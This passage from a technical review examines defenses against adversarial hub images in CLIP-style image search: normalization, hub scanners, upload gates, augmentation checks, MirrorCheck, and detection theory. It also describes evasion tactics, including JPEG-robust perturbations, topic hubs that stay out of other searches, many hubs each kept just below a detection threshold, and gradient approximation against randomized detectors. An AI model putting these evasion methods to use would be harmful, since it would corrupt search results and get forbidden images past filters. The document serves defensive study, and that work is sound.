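| Hub aimed at | Tested on | First, no defense | First, normalized | Top ten, no defense | Top ten, normalized |
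|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | All captions | 85.1 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 12.2 |
| One word | Captions with that word | 28.6 | 22.9 | 61.7 | 53.6 |
| One cluster of queries | Captions in that cluster | 100.0 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

Normalization completely removes the universal hub from first place. The remaining 12.2% probably comes from the selective rule. Without the defense, the hub was in the top five but not first for 13.0% of captions. If the image ranked first isn't in the activation set, the system keeps the raw ranking, so the hub stays in the top five.

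Hubs aimed at one cluster still rank high because the formula penalizes images for matching many bank queries, and a general bank contains few queries on the hub's topic. Suppose such a hub has a similarity of 0.45 to the user's query, and 0.45, 0.18 and 0.15 to the three bank queries. It matches only one bank query, so its score is 0.99, higher than the true match's 0.94.

Zhang and colleagues also object to the data and computation the defense requires. They estimate that a representative bank might need millions or billions of queries, and that the site would have to recompute its data whenever the gallery changes. If it recomputes only periodically, a new hub remains effective until the next update. A faster variant compares each gallery item with only its nearest bank queries, which makes the defense more than 100 times faster but less effective. With this variant, universal hubs ranked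 first for 3.3% of captions and in the top ten for 45.2%.

Adding one image can take little computation, though. The site only has to store one penalty per image, and it can calculate the penalty for a new image from that image's similarities to the bank. It can also store the highest similarity for each bank query to detect when a new image enters the activation set. Replacing the bank takes much more computation. With a million images and a million bank queries, the site would have to compute a trillion similarities.

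### Scanning the index

A site can search its index for hubs and remove them instead of adjusting every score. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner from Cisco that works with several common vector databases. The scanner samples queries, retrieves the 20 nearest items for each, and counts how often each item appears, giving more weight to high positions and close matches. It then measures how far each item's count is above the median, since a few extreme hubs would distort an average.

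A second test clusters the queries by meaning and measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how evenly an item's appearances are spread across the clusters. Universal hubs scored 0.92 and single-topic hubs 0.06. The scanner also checks whether an item keeps its rank when a little noise is added to the queries, and looks for near-duplicates in case an attacker has uploaded many copies. It combines the results into one score.

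Habler and colleagues planted ten universal hubs in a gallery of about 5,000 COCO images, encoded with a CLIP ViT-B/32. The scanner found nine of the hubs when it could raise ten alerts, and all ten when it could raise 20. These hubs were somewhat idealized, because Habler and colleagues optimized the embeddings directly instead of perturbing images. A perturbed image doesn't quite reach the ideal embedding, so a real hub may stand out a little less.

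The choice of sample queries also affects detection. In these tests, half were items from the collection and half were cluster centers. A hub aimed at captions can sit in the gap between image and text embeddings, where it may not be especially close to other images. The scanner also accepts real text queries, so a site with text search should use them.

Topic hubs are harder to find with a fixed number of alerts. In one test, the gallery held ten adversarial topic hubs and 15 harmless items that ranked high for all kinds of queries. All ten alerts were for harmless items, so the scanner found none of the attacks. The topic hubs still scored higher than nearly everything else, and a scan that used only queries on the right topic found all of them. But the site's operators don't know which topic an attacker has chosen. The COCO test divided the queries into 40 topics, and ten alerts for each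 would mean checking up to 400 of about 5,000 images.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a general count would catch cluster hubs but could miss word hubs. With 25,000 captions and ten results for each, an average COCO image appears about 50 times. The cluster hubs reached the top ten for 18.4% of unrelated captions, or roughly 4,600, so a scanner should find them easily even though normalization failed. The word hubs appeared for only 0.7% of all captions, or about 175, which an ordinary popular image could plausibly match.

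To estimate false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned a million text passages from MS MARCO, a collection from web search results. The 1,000 highest-scoring passages all scored below 10, whereas the planted hubs in the other tests scored 13 to 17, so a threshold of 10 would give no false alarms. However, those hubs were planted in galleries of only about 5,000 items. With 10,000 sampled queries and 20 results each, an average item appears 40 times in the small gallery but only 0.2 times in the large one, so the scores may not be on the same scale. A better test would plant hubs in the large collection. Habler and colleagues also list attackers who know about the scanner as an open problem.

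### Checking for hubs at upload

A periodic scan leaves a new hub in the results until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, test each item before it enters the index. Their experiments use text documents, not images, but the calculation works for any embeddings. The system keeps M *sentinel queries* and stores the similarity m_10(q_i) of the tenth-best item for each one. It then calculates the share of sentinels for which a new item d would enter the top ten:

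$$h(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[s(d,q_i)>m_{10}(q_i)\big]$$

The indicator **1** is 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. If h exceeds a threshold, the system holds the item for review.

With 5,571 sentinels and 100,000 documents, the chosen threshold was about four sentinels, while an average document would be in the top ten for 0.6 sentinels. The check took 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to add a document, or 3.1%. This suggests that a site can measure hubness for each upload without recomputing everything.

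The gate caught every universal hub. It also wrongly held about 1% of ordinary documents and 86% of natural hubs, which look the same as adversarial hubs by this measure. Pathak and Sharma suggest checking where a document came from to tell the two kinds of hub apart.

The attacker in this study knew about the gate and tried to make hubs that ranked high for one topic but stayed out of other searches. The table shows the results as the attacker put more weight on staying hidden. All figures are percentages.

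| Topic queries with the hub in the top ten | All sentinels with the hub in the top ten | Hubs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 21.1 | 100.0 |
| 59 | 6.6 | 100.0 |
| 25 | 1.1 | 92.5 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 35.5 |

The attacker could avoid the gate only by giving up most of the hub's effect. Pathak and Sharma attribute this to how text embeddings cluster. The center of one topic's queries points in much the same direction as the center of all queries, so a hub that moves toward the topic also moves toward everything else. This explanation fails for a topic far from the rest. In a small collection of COVID-19 research, an effective topic hub passed the gate. Detection also depends on the encoder, and with one of the five encoders the gate caught only 58% of topic hubs.

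Checking each topic separately did not reliably improve Pathak and Sharma's gate, which seems to contradict Habler and colleagues' result. This is partly because the two systems raise alerts differently. Habler and colleagues' general scan failed because harmless hubs filled its fixed quota of ten. Pathak and Sharma's gate uses a threshold instead, so it can flag topic hubs and harmless hubs together, but the harmless ones are false alarms.

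The threshold and the sentinels would need new tests for an image gallery. Zhang and colleagues' word hubs suggest that narrow attacks on captions can be fairly hard to detect in CLIP-like spaces. An attacker could also upload many weak hubs, each just below the threshold. Pathak and Sharma propose watching for many new items that are close together, but they did not test the gate against such an attack.

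### Does the embedding survive a flip or a blur?

A site can check an image on its own by comparing the image's embedding with those of altered copies. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a flip or a slight blur, so the embeddings should be similar. An adversarial perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so altering the image may remove the perturbation's effect and change the embedding more.

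*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) tests a check that compares an image's embedding with those of its altered copies, using 100 ImageNet images perturbed at 16/255 to match unrelated inputs. The six alterations include JPEG compression, blur, flips and color changes. With ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings was 0.88 for clean images and 0.37 for perturbed ones.

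The attacker can respond by including JPEG compression in the optimization. This raised the average similarity to 0.78, close to that of clean images, even though JPEG compression was only one of the six alterations. As a rough estimate, a detector with a threshold of 0.70 would flag about 0.5% of clean images and 99% of the original perturbed images, but only about 19% of the JPEG-resistant ones, assuming the similarities follow a bell curve with the reported spreads.

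But evading the check weakens the attack. The similarity between the perturbed image and its target fell from 0.77 to 0.36, and the attack's success in zero-shot classification fell from 100% to 72%. Hubs optimized to survive common transformations also rank first far less often than ordinary hubs. Such a check can therefore reduce the damage even when it misses the image, because the attacker has to use a less effective perturbation to evade it.

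The counterattack defense TTC relies on the opposite sign, that random noise moves an attacked image's embedding unusually *little*. Both patterns can hold for the same image, because an optimized perturbation may withstand small random changes but stop working when a flip or compression changes many pixels in a coordinated way. So a site can't assume that attacked images are generally more or less stable than clean ones, and has to set the direction of the test separately for each alteration.

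### Redrawing the image from its caption

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model under attack to describe the image in words. An image generator then draws a new picture from that description, and an image encoder compares it with the original. If an attack has made the model describe a dog as a truck, the new picture shows a truck and the similarity is low.

Fares and colleagues tested this on captioning, question answering and classification, but not on retrieval. With the captioning model BLIP-2 and ten encoders for the comparison, the average similarity was 0.67 for clean images and at most 0.40 under two attacks that make the model produce a chosen caption. Detection accuracy was 93.0% for one attack and 97.8% for the other. It was 84.5% for the chatbot LLaVA under a different attack. Across all models and attacks, accuracy ranged from about 65% to 99%.

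To make their defense harder to attack, Fares and colleagues choose the generator and encoders at random for each image and add a little noise to the encoders' weights. They also designed an attack for someone who knows all the available models. Because word choice has no gradient, this attacker trains a small network to approximate that step when computing gradients. Fares and colleagues report that the randomized detector remains useful under this attack, and argue that the number of possible combinations makes such attacks computationally intractable. Athalye and colleagues disproved a similar claim about random resizing and padding by averaging gradients over random draws.

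CLIP doesn't write captions, so a CLIP search site would have to adapt this method, and could do so with a separate captioning model. An image perturbed only for CLIP would probably still get a correct caption, and the generator would produce roughly the right picture from it. The site would then have to compare the upload with the generated picture using its own CLIP encoder, because a different encoder might give the two similar embeddings and miss the displaced embedding that causes the harm. Running a captioning model and an image generator for every upload would also take much more computation than comparing a few altered copies.

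A single dot product with the mean query embedding might also detect universal hubs, because such a hub lies far closer to that mean than an ordinary image does. An attacker can't hide a universal hub from this test without lowering the average similarity on which the attack depends. The test would miss topic hubs, and nobody seems to have measured its false alarm rate on a large image gallery.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

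Detectors for single images have a poor record. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) showed how to evade all ten detectors it examined. Many failed even when the attacker didn't know which detector was in use. Attacked images didn't need to have the features that the detectors' designers had thought typical of them.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason to doubt that perturbed images can be detected reliably. Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust at radius ε, meaning it labels the clean image correctly and, for every perturbed version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects the image. Tramèr proves that this system can be converted into a classifier that gives the right label at radius ε/2 without rejecting anything.

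The proof considers an image that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts it, the defender uses its label. If not, the defender searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within that distance and the detector accepts it. The label is correct in both cases because the accepted image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, where the detector accepts only images with the right label.

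Searching all those images would take far too long in practice, but researchers don't know how to get much more robustness even with unlimited computing time. A detector's claimed robustness is therefore suspect if it implies a classifier more robust than any known. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into an equally slow detector that is robust at ε.

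The theorem covers classification, but it extends to image-to-text search over a fixed set of captions if each image's own captions count as the correct labels. The original CLIP ViT-B/16 ranks a correct caption first for 53.2% of clean COCO images. A perfect detector for it at 4/255 would therefore imply a system with 53.2% R@1 under any attack at 2/255. In Cui and colleagues' tests at 2/255, the best fine-tuned encoder of that size reached only 31.0%, and those tests used only ordinary PGD. A claim of near-perfect detection for this encoder would need very strong evidence.

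This result affects hub detection less. A scanner only has to catch perturbed images that match a great many wrong captions, rather than all those that match even one, and the theorem doesn't cover how hard that is.

### Ten attacks among a million images

Even a good detector can be of little use when attacks are rare. Suppose a gallery of a million images contains ten perturbed ones, and a detector catches 95% of perturbed images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It finds 9 or 10 of the attacks but also flags about 10,000 clean images:

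$$0.95\times 10 = 9.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01\times 999{,}990\approx 10{,}000$$

About one alert in 1,050 is real. At 30 seconds per alert, a moderator would need 83 hours to review them all and may well miss the few real attacks, because small-radius perturbations are hard to see.

For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean image in 100,000. The augmentation experiment used 100 images, far too few to measure such a rate. MirrorCheck's threshold is also poorly suited to rare attacks. It is set to maximize the share of attacked images caught minus the share of clean images wrongly flagged, so one percentage point of false alarms counts as much as one point of missed attacks, even though in this gallery the first is 10,000 images and the second is a tenth of an image.

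Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their errors were independent. Two detectors with the rates above would then flag about 100 clean images and catch about nine attacks. Real detectors probably share many errors, because both may misclassify unusual images such as diagrams or screenshots. Requiring agreement also means that an attacker who knows about both detectors needs to fool only one.

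Hub counts work better when attacks are rare because a universal hub's count is so extreme. With ImageBind on COCO, the adversarial hub ranked first about 200 times as often as the strongest natural hub, so a threshold between the two would catch the adversarial hub without any false alarms in that gallery. Hub counts also let moderators start with the items that affect the most searches. Pathak and Sharma's gate has a much lower threshold, so it can catch hubs that appear in fewer searches, but at a false-alarm rate of about 1% it would hold about 10,000 ordinary items in every million uploads.

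The site can also reduce the harm from false alarms by lowering a flagged image's rank instead of removing it. Query-bank normalization lowers ranks automatically, and it improves clean recall by also demoting natural hubs. If the flagged image is a query, the site can ask the user for another photograph. Many sites have little reason to check queries, because a missed attack usually spoils only the attacker's own search. But a site that filters uploads by image search has good reason to check them, because a single missed query lets a forbidden image through.
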